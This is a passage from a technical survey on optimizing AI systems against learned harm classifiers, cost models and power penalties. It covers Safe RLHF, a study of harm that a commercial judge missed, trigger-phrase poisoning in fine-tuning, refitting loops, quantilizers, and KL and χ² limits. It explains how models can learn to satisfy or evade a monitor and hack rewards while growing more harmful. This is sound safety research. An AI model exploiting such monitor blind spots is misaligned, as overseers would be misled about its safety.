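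Other papers on this approach measure their results with learned models. *BeaverTails* (2023) illustrates the effect of Safe RLHF by showing that cost falls, as scored by a fixed cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with one that should hold with high probability, but its plots of harm and helpfulness use the cost and reward models that its researchers trained. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs. These stricter constraints address the problem with averages, but they still apply to the learned cost, so a harmful response counts as safe under all of them if the cost model gives it a low cost.

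### When a classifier misses 1% of harmful outputs

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to satisfy the monitor without behaving better. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also describes this risk for learned reward models. A classifier that looks excellent before a model is trained against it may therefore be of little use afterwards.

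Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier flags 990 of the harmful outputs, misses 10 and flags no harmless ones. Harmful outputs get 1 more in task reward than harmless ones, perhaps because they take a forbidden shortcut, and every flagged output gets a penalty of 2. The scores are 0 for harmless outputs, −1 for flagged harmful outputs and +1 for missed harmful outputs. As in the earlier examples, training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(β × score).

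| β | Harmful outputs | Flagged outputs | Share of harmful outputs the classifier misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.9% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 36% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.06% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 77% | less than 0.001% | almost 100% |

Gentle optimization makes the model much safer. Under stronger optimization, harm rises far above its original level, while the number of flagged outputs keeps falling. A developer who watched only the classifier would think the model was still getting safer. Testing the classifier again on the original outputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would still catch 99% of the harmful ones.

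The result depends on harmful outputs earning extra task reward. If they earned no more than harmless ones, those the classifier misses would score the same as harmless outputs, and training would not favour them. As β rose, the share of outputs that are harmful would fall from 10% towards 0.11%, and all the remaining harm would still be of the kind the classifier misses. A 1% miss rate is therefore most dangerous when harm or power helps with the task.

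### What happened to the harm that a judge missed

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of concentration directly. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, against Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus this probability. The researchers were especially interested in harmful responses that Jev passed as safe with at least 93% confidence. A system that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger judge would not check these responses again.

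Before any training, they compared Jev's verdicts with human labels. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, or 11.2%, but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two open safety classifiers had similar miss rates, and each missed about half of the 30 responses that Jev had missed. If Jev's errors had been independent of those of one of these classifiers, the two would have had only about three misses in common. Adding a second classifier to Jev is therefore a weaker safeguard than that classifier's accuracy suggests. Requiring 99% confidence from Jev cut the misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses would then have needed a stronger judge.

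Two other models scored the responses for harm during training, but their scores did not affect the reward. According to the main scoring model, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically clear in seven. But in most runs the harm that Jev caught fell faster, so missed harm made up a growing share of what remained. This resembles the first step in the table above, where total harm falls while the classifier misses a larger share of it.

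The outcome was worse when Lee and colleagues turned the probability into a yes-or-no reward, giving 1 if it was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In both runs, the classifier confidently passed more harmful responses. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward is the same for every response that passes. When the reward is based on the probability itself, a harmful response that scores 0.05 earns slightly less than a harmless one that scores 0.01, so the model still has some incentive to improve. MACHIAVELLI's artificial conscience also used a threshold, which makes its good results more surprising.

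Two further runs used WildGuard, one of the open classifiers, instead of Jev. Passed harm, as measured by the second reference model, rose significantly in one of them.

The reference models also make mistakes. Two people checked 200 responses from the end of training. Of the responses that Jev had passed but the reference models had flagged, they judged only 13.3% to be harmful, so some of the harmful passes counted earlier may have been false alarms. They also confirmed ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. The stronger judge meant to check uncertain cases would have caught none of these ten, and no other language model that Lee and colleagues tried, including frontier models, caught more than one.

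Even so, the training made the models safer on HarmBench, an outside test with a set of harmful requests and its own classifier for whether a model complied. The compliance rate of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3% after training with Jev's probability as the reward for harmful prompts and an added reward for helpfulness on other prompts.

This success may not carry over to a power penalty. The reward for harmful prompts came only from the judge, so a harmful answer earned no extra reward for helping the person who asked. In a task where power helps, as in the MACHIAVELLI games, power-seeking that the classifier missed would avoid the penalty and also earn task reward.

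A model can also get a high safety score by becoming useless. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts short stock refusals, needlessly cautious answers, and output that only looks safe as reward hacking. It identifies them with a separate judge that was not used in training. Lee and colleagues tried to prevent such refusals by penalizing them on harmless prompts.

### A harm critic that sets a weight

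A harm score can also guide training without being part of the reward. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) use it to protect language models during fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate new examples and may lose its earlier safety training. Their loss is

(1 − w) × imitation loss + w × KL divergence from the original model

where the weight *w* rises with a critic's harm score *s*, between 0 and 1. The model imitates low-risk examples fairly freely but has to stay closer to its original behaviour on high-risk ones.

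The experiments tested two critics. One was a language model that scored the responses of both the original model and the model in training. The other was a small classifier that read the original model's internal activations before it produced any text. The classifier's score depends only on the input and the original model, so fine-tuning can't change it. With either critic, the score sets a weight in the loss, and the loss doesn't reward the model for lowering the score. Optimization therefore creates much less pressure to exploit the critic's errors than it does when a designer subtracts the score from a reward.

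Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples each. The models complied with more than 96% of harmful test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, but with only 2% to 9% after fine-tuning with the adaptive weight. An existing method with a fixed constraint held compliance to between 4% and 14%. Much of the protection therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour, not from the critic. The critic made a clearer difference when the harmful examples contained a secret trigger phrase. With the trigger present, four of the five models complied with 21% to 46% of prompts under the fixed constraint and 4% to 18% under the adaptive weight.

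Goel and colleagues also bound how much an imperfect critic can worsen the result. Under simplified assumptions, the damage is at most a constant times the average of |s − r|, where *s* is the critic's score and *r* is the true risk. An average error of 0.01 could mean that the critic gives 1% of the examples a score of 0 when their true risk is 1, and the model would imitate those examples with the weakest protection available.

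Relying on the critic's average error is easier to justify here than for a planner, because the training examples are fixed and the model can't add more of the ones the critic misjudges. But whoever supplies the examples can. If an attacker fills the training set with misjudged examples, the average error on that set rises from 0.01 to 1, and the bound then permits 100 times as much damage. A planner under a learned power penalty can cause a similar shift without an attacker.

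## Refitting the estimates where the policy goes

When a planner moves into states where its estimated penalty is wrong, designers can gather data there and train the estimator again. This refitting repeats five steps:

1. Run the planner against the current estimate.
2. Record the states it reaches.
3. Obtain better target values for those states.
4. Retrain the estimator on all the data so far.
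5. Return to the first step.

In the service-corridor example, the robot takes the shortcut in the first round because the learned penalty for it is 0. Suppose the designers then have someone try the archive and server-room doors from the corridor, and both open. After retraining, the learned penalty is 2 and the shortcut's score falls from 1 to 0, so the robot takes the plain route in the next round.

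The third step is essential here because the robot walked down the corridor without touching the doors, so a record of its movements contains nothing about what lies behind them. If the designers had retrained only on that record, the penalty would have stayed at 0 no matter how many times they repeated the loop.

The AUP gridworld experiments, where the auxiliary Q-functions kept learning throughout, appear to be the only published ones that refitted a power penalty. Other evidence on refitting comes from imitation learning, learned world models and learned rewards.

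### From imitation learning to planning

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. If it trains only on the expert's own runs, it rarely sees how to recover from a mistake, so one mistake can lead to many. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the loop as DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In a racing game, training on more laps of human driving brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the learned policy drove while the human supplied the correct steering for the images it encountered, and the policy then retrained on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes DAgger's robustness to the policy learning the effects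 of its own actions.

Suppose each step of a task incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and a policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Over T steps, its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. If ε is instead the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, the limit is uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the first limit is 10. The second is 0.1 if u is 1, but it is also 10 if a single mistake can ruin the whole run, because u is then 100. Gaining power may be such a mistake, since nobody may be able to take the power back.

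DAgger's guarantee requires an expert who gives the right answer in every state the policy reaches. The learning algorithm must be no-regret, meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The class of policies must also include one that fits the pooled data well. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or one picked from it at random, but not the last one.

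Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended DAgger to planners that search against a learned model of the world, a setting closer to that of a power penalty. If designers fit such a model only once, to exploratory data, it may badly underestimate costs where those data are sparse, and the planner then favors plans that lead there. In the extended loop, half of each new batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration. The model's average error in the states the policy visits is therefore at most twice its average error on the batch, however far the policy has moved from the exploratory data.

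The exploratory half of the data helps correct penalties that are estimated too high. The planner avoids actions with such penalties, so its own runs never collect the evidence that would lower the estimates. Those runs can expose a penalty that is too low, because the planner favours actions that it expects to be penalised less. In Ross and Bagnell's tests on a simulated helicopter, an older method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then levelled off, while DAgger reached good performance with every source of exploration they tried.

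Ross and Bagnell prove that, if the planner solves its problem well and the exploration covers what good policies do, the loop either finds a good policy or shows that no model in the class fits the pooled data. The guarantee depends on the model's average error, not its largest. But when costs lie between 0 and 1, it multiplies that average by γ/(1 − γ)², which is about 62,000 at γ = 0.996.

Refitting is harder for a power penalty than for a world model. A robot can learn a world model by acting and observing what happens, but the target for an auxiliary Q-function is the best return attainable from a state, which one attempt doesn't reveal. If the robot tries an auxiliary goal from a new state, its average return can't exceed the best attainable and may fall short. The shortfall will probably be small in familiar places and larger in new ones, so the measured gain in power will tend to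 be too low.

Designers could instead refit a world model and compute the auxiliary values by planning with it. The model would have to be accurate wherever any auxiliary policy would go, including behind doors that the penalized robot never opens.

### A relabelling experiment

Bakshi and Bose tested one round of refitting on a learned reward, in the task where a simulated robot arm opens a drawer. They trained a scorer on 250 labeled pairs of recorded clips, ran the planner against it, and collected another 250 labels on pairs from the planner's own episodes. They then compared a scorer trained on all 500 labels with one trained on 500 ordinary labels, running hard search against each. They also tested a cautious ensemble, which subtracts one standard deviation from the average of five scorers.

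| Labels | One scorer: true return | Drawer opened | Cautious ensemble: true return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary | 504 | 11 of 20 runs | 801 | 10 of 10 runs |
| 250 ordinary, 250 from the planner's episodes | 834 | 8 of 10 runs | 975 | 10 of 10 runs |

With one scorer, the success rate went from 55% to 80% after relabelling, but with so few runs that difference could easily be chance. With the ensemble, the policy opened the drawer every time under either set of labels, so relabelling raised the return but not the success rate.

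With 500 labels, hard search beat the cloned policy's score of 898 only when Bakshi and Bose combined relabelling with the ensemble. One scorer with 2,000 ordinary labels had achieved much the same, so the main benefit of relabelling in this task was needing fewer labels. It would be more useful to know whether relabelling helps on the plate task, where 2,000 ordinary labels did not.

Better targets were easy to obtain because a program supplied the labels and could rank any two clips. For a power penalty, obtaining them may be the hardest part of the loop.

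### Learning during training or beforehand

In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent updated both its auxiliary Q-functions and the Q-function for its penalized reward at every step. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained the auxiliary network first and then froze it.

Continued learning lets the estimates reflect new states, but it also changes the penalty while the policy is learning from it. The estimated penalty for the shortcut starts at 2, falls to 0 once the cleaning robot has learned its way down the corridor, and returns to 2 only after the robot has tried the other doors. A policy that learned at the same time might avoid the shortcut, then adopt it, then have to unlearn it. The convergence proof for AUP shows that such changes eventually die out, but it assumes unlimited exploration.

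Freezing the estimates gives the policy a stable reward, which makes learning easier and failures simpler to diagnose. But the estimates become outdated once the policy reaches new states. If the designers freeze them while the shortcut's penalty is 0, the penalty will stay at 0 whatever the policy experiences later.

Refitting in rounds is a compromise, since the estimate changes only between rounds. Dai and colleagues refitted this way, retraining their cost model on responses from the latest language model. The planner can still exploit the estimate within a round, and longer rounds give it more time to do so.

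### Having to gain power to measure it

The main objection to refitting is that an agent may have to enter a state before anyone learns how much power the state gives it. In the racing game, the kart could fall off the track and return to the middle, but a robot that has taken over the building's servers may be harder to reset. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even in SafeLife, AUP "can still make expensive mistakes during training".

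Simulation avoids this danger if the simulator includes the relevant power. Designers can put a simulated robot in the corridor, let it pursue each auxiliary goal, and reset it afterwards. But if they modelled the archive door as part of the wall, the corridor will appear to give no access to the archive in every run.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) provides some evidence on how good a simulator has to be. The paper's method uses simulated runs to decide which experiences an agent should learn from. In one gridworld, a model trained on 50 episodes of random behaviour was good enough. In another, a bucket made every tomato look watered to the agent, and the method worked only with a simulator that tracked which tomatoes were actually watered. A simulator can therefore be approximate, but it must not share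 the error the designers are trying to correct.

Small-scale trials measure real consequences. Designers might lend the robot a key to one empty cupboard and see what that lets it do. The effect of larger gains is harder to predict, because trials with a few keys would give no warning of what the robot could do once a tenth key completed the set.

Human labelling can avoid the visit, because people can judge a plan before the robot carries it out. A caretaker knows what the master key opens and can label a proposal to take it. This seems the best reply to the objection for kinds of power that people already understand. But close comparisons may be too hard for labellers. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, two people comparing the planner's own proposals called about 70% of the pairs ties. The figure for recorded clips was 13% to 18%.

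The objection therefore remains strongest for power that the simulator leaves out and people don't recognise. In those cases, the designers may not get the right label until the agent has gained the power.

### Whether the loop settles

In a small environment with correct targets, repeated refitting must eventually remove the errors that the policy exploits, but this can take many rounds. Suppose a robot has a million possible plans, and 1,000 of them have penalties so underestimated that they outscore the best plan. If each refit corrects only the plan the robot has just tried, the robot will choose one of these plans in each of the first 1,000 rounds, even though the estimator was badly wrong about only 0.1% of plans at the start. If each correction also fixes 99 similar plans, ten rounds are enough. With a neural network, though, a correction may also introduce errors into estimates that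 were already right.

Ross and Bagnell's guarantee covers the last policy only if successive policies come to visit nearly the same states, and they don't guarantee that this will happen. The last policy performed well in their experiments, but the guarantee for the whole sequence still allows for bad policies along the way. Even if 99 out of 100 policies leave the building's locks alone, the remaining one may do damage that no later refit can undo.

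Retraining can also entrench a mistake. Every trip down the corridor that leaves the doors untried is consistent with the learned value of 0 for the archive, so the estimate looks better supported after each round. If an earlier robot opened the archive door ten times, a million such trips would make those ten examples a tiny part of the dataset, and the network might fit them poorly while fitting the rest well. Ross and Bagnell keep exploration at half of the data for this reason.

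### Screening experience before learning from it

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which Opryshko and colleagues tested, is meant to stop an agent from learning to exploit a faulty reward. In one of their gridworlds, the agent should push a box upwards, but it gets a reward of 5 each time it steps on a faulty cell. The behavior that collects this bonus most often also moves the box down.

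When the agent receives a reward that differs from its reward model's prediction, MCVL trains two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it. MCVL then simulates both policies and scores them with the original agent's reward model and Q-function. The agent may learn from the experience only if the first copy scores at least as well as the second. In the box example, the first copy goes after the bonus and neglects the box, so it gets a lower score and MCVL discards the experience.

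Comparing policies before and after a single update did not work reliably. By the time the policy changes, the learned values already favour the new behaviour, so the score no longer penalises it.

In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, ordinary agents exploited the faulty rewards, while agents with MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training with MCVL on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if each copy's score is within ε of its true return, accepting an experience can make the resulting policy at most 2ε worse.

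They also tried freezing the reward model after its initial training while the policy kept learning. The policy performed as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, which suggests that a stale estimate can be good enough if the early data are sound. But in one of ten runs with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model. The predicted return rose far above anything achievable while the policy's true performance collapsed.

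MCVL needs initial data free of exploitation. Without any initial training, it did no better than an ordinary agent, and Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated starting point "can entrench bad preferences". This is a serious problem if a power penalty starts out too low. Suppose designers used MCVL to screen the cleaning robot's experience, with task reward minus the estimated penalty as the score, and the robot opened the archive door from the service corridor. A copy of the robot that learned from this would switch to the plain route, which scores 0.5 under the current estimate, while a copy that ignored it would keep taking the shortcut, which scores 1. MCVL would therefore discard the experience that could correct the penalty.

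Designers could instead accept all experiences that raise an estimated penalty and screen only those that lower one. The estimator would then still receive evidence of unexpected power, and the agent would find it harder to lower its penalty by feeding the estimator misleading data. Some overestimates would remain, making the agent more cautious than it needs to be.

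## Limiting how hard the planner optimizes

Refitting corrects an error only after somebody has found it, which may be too late if the error has let an agent gain lasting power. Designers can also assume that some errors will remain and limit how strongly the planner selects for them. Nobody appears to have tested this approach with a learned power penalty. The evidence for it comes from proofs and from experiments with other flawed or learned rewards.

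### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the agent needs a reference distribution over actions, such as one that gives each action the probability that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

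Suppose the cleaning robot's reference distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans and q is 1%. The robot ranks the plans by task reward minus estimated penalty and picks one of the best ten at random. If some plans are more likely than others, the robot instead takes the best plans whose reference probabilities add up to 1% and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference distribution, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves. Write D(a) for the reference probability of plan *a* and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. If each plan has a cost c(a) that is never negative, then

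Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

so the average cost is at most 1/q times the reference's average cost. The designers don't have to know which plans are costly, or why.

Suppose the estimate badly understates power for 0.1% of the reference plans. A quantilizer with q at 1% is at most 100 times as likely as the reference to choose one of these plans, so it does so at most 10% of the time. It reaches that limit only if all the misjudged plans are in the top 1%. A planner that always takes the plan with the highest score might choose one every time.

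A smaller q allows better plans but weakens this protection. The last column below uses the earlier Gaussian example, in which exact scores and λ-weighted penalty errors are independent and have equal variance. It leaves out the badly misjudged plans.

| q | Highest possible chance of a misjudged plan | Average exact score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.24 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.88 |
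| 0.1% | 100% | 2.38 |

Going from 10% to 1% adds 0.64 to the exact score and multiplies the possible risk by ten. The next tenfold increase in risk adds only 0.50.

Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on cost has a higher estimated score. A strategy that makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely could exceed the limit, because that plan might carry all the cost. A strategy that stays within the limit therefore gets the highest estimated score by giving the top-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows.

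Best-of-*n* sampling from the reference distribution gives the same kind of protection, because the chance of drawing a misjudged plan is at most *n* times the chance with a single sample. Training a policy to behave like a quantilizer without drawing samples is harder, and is an open problem according to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

### Using the average error

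The worst-case bounds for AUP require knowing the largest error in any state, which nobody can measure in a large environment. A quantilizer's guarantee requires only the average error over the reference distribution, which designers can estimate by testing reference plans. *Another view of quantilizers* describes the method as cautious optimization of an estimate that is accurate on average but may be wrong in the worst possible places.

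Let *k* be the average amount by which the reference plans' scores are too high, counting only the plans whose scores are too high. The quantilizer's average exact score is then at least its average estimated score minus *k*/*q*. Suppose *k* is 0.01, doing nothing scores 0, and the estimated scores average 0.5 for the top 10% of plans and 0.8 for the top 1%. With *q* at 10%, the robot's exact score averages at least 0.4, so it should act. With *q* at 1%, the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.2, and a cautious robot that had to use this *q* would do nothing.

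Leaving scores that are too low out of *k* matters because they can cancel out scores that are too high. Suppose λ is 1 and the penalty is 1 too high for 90% of reference plans and 9 too low for the rest. The average error is zero, but a quantilizer with q at 10% might choose only plans from the second group, whose scores are all 9 too high. Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to cases where scores can also be too low, and shows that the guarantee weakens as the largest possible underestimate grows. If scores can be too high or too low by any amount, only a policy that copies the reference distribution has a guarantee.

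Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its true performance depended on how long it stayed up and how far it travelled. Each quantilizer learned by imitating only the human demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward. In all three tasks, quantilizers had better true performance than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

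Quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation of all the demonstrations. A quantilizer with q at 1% did much better with the one-legged robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions for the guarantee. The guarantee limits how much a quantilizer can lose, but doesn't ensure that it will do better than imitation.

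### When the agent chooses many times

According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games because the factor 1/q applies to each choice. If the robot quantilizes separately at each of 20 steps with q at 50%, a sequence of actions can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as in the reference distribution. If the reference robot had a one-in-a-million chance of getting into the server room, the quantilizing robot might do so nearly every time.

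Choosing once among complete policies avoids this multiplication. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops this approach for agents that act over many steps, representing the unknown cost as an unknown penalty in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives an upper bound on how much true reward a quantilizing agent can lose when some states show it a false reward. The bound is weak if the agent must spend most of its time travelling between high-reward states, but the paper suggests that the agent may still often earn more true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

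Retraining can cause the same multiplication. If designers train a new reference policy on the quantilizer's output after each round, three rounds of quantilizing with q at 10% can make a dangerous plan 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

### Penalties on divergence from a reference policy

Developers of language models usually limit optimization differently, by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained policy and a reference policy. Weighting outputs by exp(β × score), as in the earlier examples, gives the best policy under this penalty when the multiple is 1/β. A KL penalty therefore doesn't rule out results like the one in the harm-classifier example, where 77% of outputs were harmful when β was 8.

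KL divergence is an average over everything the policy does, so a policy can make a few plans much more likely while adding little divergence. This is a serious weakness when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reference policy's scores have a heavy upper tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little divergence.

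The policy in the proof copies the reference except that it raises the chance of a score above some threshold *t* to about 1/t. If scores average zero under the reference, this adds about 1 to the average score. If the share of reference plans that score above *t* is 1/t², the divergence from the reference is 0.036 for a threshold of 100 and 0.0008 for a threshold of 10,000, so favoring rarer plans gives the same gain with almost no divergence. If the share instead shrinks exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence stays close to 1 at both thresholds.

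Such a policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time. If its high scores come from errors, its true performance is hardly better than the reference's. The proof shows only that these policies exist, and the paper says that what a policy learns depends on the course of training. The paper also proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true performance grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed.

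The paper's tests of real reward models illustrate the second case. The researchers searched for strings that a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored unusually high. They then considered a chatbot that produced the best string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as usual. Its average reward would rise by about 0.02, but its divergence would be 13, more than if it had picked the best of 60,000 answers. The chatbot would almost never have written such text otherwise, so a KL penalty would easily prevent this.

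The AUP penalty can't fall below zero, so an upper limit on the task reward also limits how high the estimated score can go, and the score has no heavy upper tail. But a policy can still make plans with moderately high scores far more likely.

A KL penalty on actions may also fail to reflect an action's consequences. Suppose the reference robot takes the master key 1% of the time. A robot that always takes it is penalized for a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, at that step. If it then acts as the reference robot would when holding the key, the penalty doesn't grow, however long it keeps the key. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports that Laidlaw and colleagues found KL penalties on actions could be ineffective and suggested comparing how often policies visit each state. But the paper's proof about heavy tails also applies to that comparison.

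### A limit based on the error's spread

Recent work uses χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. It is the average of (*w* − 1)² over the reference distribution, where *w* is the factor by which the planner multiplies a plan's reference probability. According to Bakshi and Bose, Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that χ² penalties give guarantees for language models that KL penalties cannot.

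The difference can be large. A quantilizer with q at 10% never makes a plan more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. Its χ² divergence is 9, and its KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. Suppose designers adopt only one of these figures as a limit, and 0.1% of reference plans are dangerous.

| Limit on the planner | Highest possible chance of a dangerous plan |
|---|---|
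| No plan more than ten times as likely | 1% |
| χ² divergence at most 9 | 9.6% |
| KL divergence at most 2.3 | 43% |

Bakshi and Bose use χ² divergence to limit the damage from a scorer's errors. Call the planner's gain the average score of the plans it favours minus the average score of the reference plans. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in the scores across the reference plans. They prove that

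|exact gain − estimated gain| ≤ σ × √χ²

The difference between the two gains equals the average, over the reference plans, of (w − 1) times the deviation of each plan's error from the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the standard deviation of w times that of the error, which is √χ² · σ. An error shared by every plan has no effect, since it doesn't change which plans the planner favours.

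The bound suits neural networks because training usually reduces the mean squared error, which also limits σ. The earlier network, which was perfect on 9,999 estimates out of 10,000 and off by 1 on the last, has a σ of 0.01. If these estimates are the scores of 10,000 equally likely plans, the error in the gain is at most 1 when the planner takes the highest-scoring plan and at most 0.1 when it draws from the top 1%.

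The gain a planner can guarantee is the estimated gain minus σ√χ². In this table, estimated scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5.

| Plans the planner draws from | Estimated gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Top 25% | 1.27 | 0.41 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −2.31 |

The guarantee assumes that the errors fall where they do the most harm. If the errors were independent noise, the exact gain would keep growing as selection became sharper, so a planner that maximizes the guarantee gives up some performance whenever the errors are harmless.

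Bakshi and Bose prove that the planner should not search at all once σ is as large as the standard deviation of the estimated scores. Every difference between the scores might then be error, so no way of selecting plans guarantees any gain. When σ is smaller, the best rule gives no weight to plans that score below a cutoff and weights the others in proportion to how far their scores exceed it. The planner sets a temperature that controls how steeply the weights rise. It is searching exactly as hard as it should when the temperature times √χ² equals σ, which it can check from its own weights.

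Adding candidates is risky under hard search, where the planner takes the single highest-scoring plan of N. The possible error grows as √(N − 1), while the best of N normally distributed scores grows much more slowly, so the guarantee keeps falling as N increases.

### Calibrating the search on 100 pairs

To use this rule, a designer has to estimate σ. One method is to train several scorers and measure how much they disagree. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, this underestimated σ by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes.

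Their alternative is to take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, have someone say which plan in each pair is better, and count how often the scorer agrees. If scores are normally distributed, an agreement rate of *c* implies a correlation of

ρ = sin(π × (c − ½))

between estimated and true scores. Agreement on 75% of pairs gives ρ = 0.71, and agreement on half of them gives 0. The rule then sets σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and the planner doesn't search if ρ is zero or less. With only 100 pairs, the estimate is rough. A measured agreement of 60% is compatible with a true rate of 50% or 70%, which would put ρ anywhere between 0 and 0.59.

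Bakshi and Bose tried the rule on the simulated robots from their search experiments, using the true returns to rank the pairs. The table gives average true return. "Equal weights" means the planner averaged all its proposals regardless of their scores.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Equal weights | Hard search | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 233 | 262 | 357 |
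| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 418 | 356 | 539 |
| Drawer, synthetic | 898 | 852 | 504 | 840 |
| Drawer, human | 898 | 852 | 216 | 852 |
| Plate, synthetic | 1,111 | 1,051 | 436 | 959 |

Under the calibrated rule, the robot arm succeeded in all 50 runs of each drawer and plate setting. But the rule never did better than equal weights in those settings, and with human labels it resulted in no search at all. On the arm, the rule was mainly useful for showing that searching wasn't worthwhile, and running the cloned policy without a planner would have been better still. On the window task, where hard search helped, the rule limited search too much to get the full gain.

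When Bakshi and Bose gave the planner the true σ, the rule lost nothing at any of 2,042 states, consistent with the theory. Hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations, and one such loss might do lasting harm.

The guarantee covers only the choice among plans at one moment. On the plate task, hard search often chose plans that compared well with the alternatives over the next 20 steps, and most of the loss came from later steps. A power penalty could fail in the same way if the agent gains power slowly.

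**Shared mistakes.** The rule can't detect an error that the scorer shares with the person who ranks the pairs. One of the researchers had labelled the scorer's training data for the drawer task. When the same researcher also ranked the 100 pairs, the agreement rate was misleadingly high, and the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. It succeeded in all 10 when the other researcher ranked the pairs, and also when the first researcher's rankings were corrected for their many ties. With a power penalty, a caretaker who doesn't know that the service corridor leads to the archive would approve the scorer's mistake, and correcting for ties wouldn't reveal it.

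### Stopping early

Designers can also stop training before it goes wrong, without changing how the planner selects. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. The paper describes a policy by its discounted frequency of taking each action in each state. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward, and training changes the policy to raise this sum. At first the policy can move straight towards higher proxy reward. When it reaches a limit on the frequencies any policy can achieve, it has to turn, and the same amount of change in behaviour then raises proxy reward by less.

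Suppose the true reward points in a direction at most θ degrees from the proxy's. True reward must rise while the policy's path stays within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction, but it might fall once the angle is larger. The rule therefore stops training when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change drops below sin θ times its highest possible value. For θ = 30 degrees, that threshold is half the highest possible value.

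Karwowski and colleagues tested this stopping rule in about 30,000 runs in small environments, including gridworlds. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs without the rule, and never fell with it. However, the rule stopped optimization so early that between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost on average, depending on the environment. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

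The rule also needs a correct upper limit on θ. If the limit is too low, training may do as much harm as without the rule. For a power penalty, θ would be the angle between task reward minus the estimated penalty and task reward minus the exact penalty. Researchers could compute θ in a gridworld, but in a large environment they would have to estimate it from states they can sample. They could then miss an error in other states, such as those behind an untried door, and set the limit too low.

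The method of Overman and Bayati, by contrast, leaves the search at full strength and adjusts only the penalty weight.

### What the reference distribution allows

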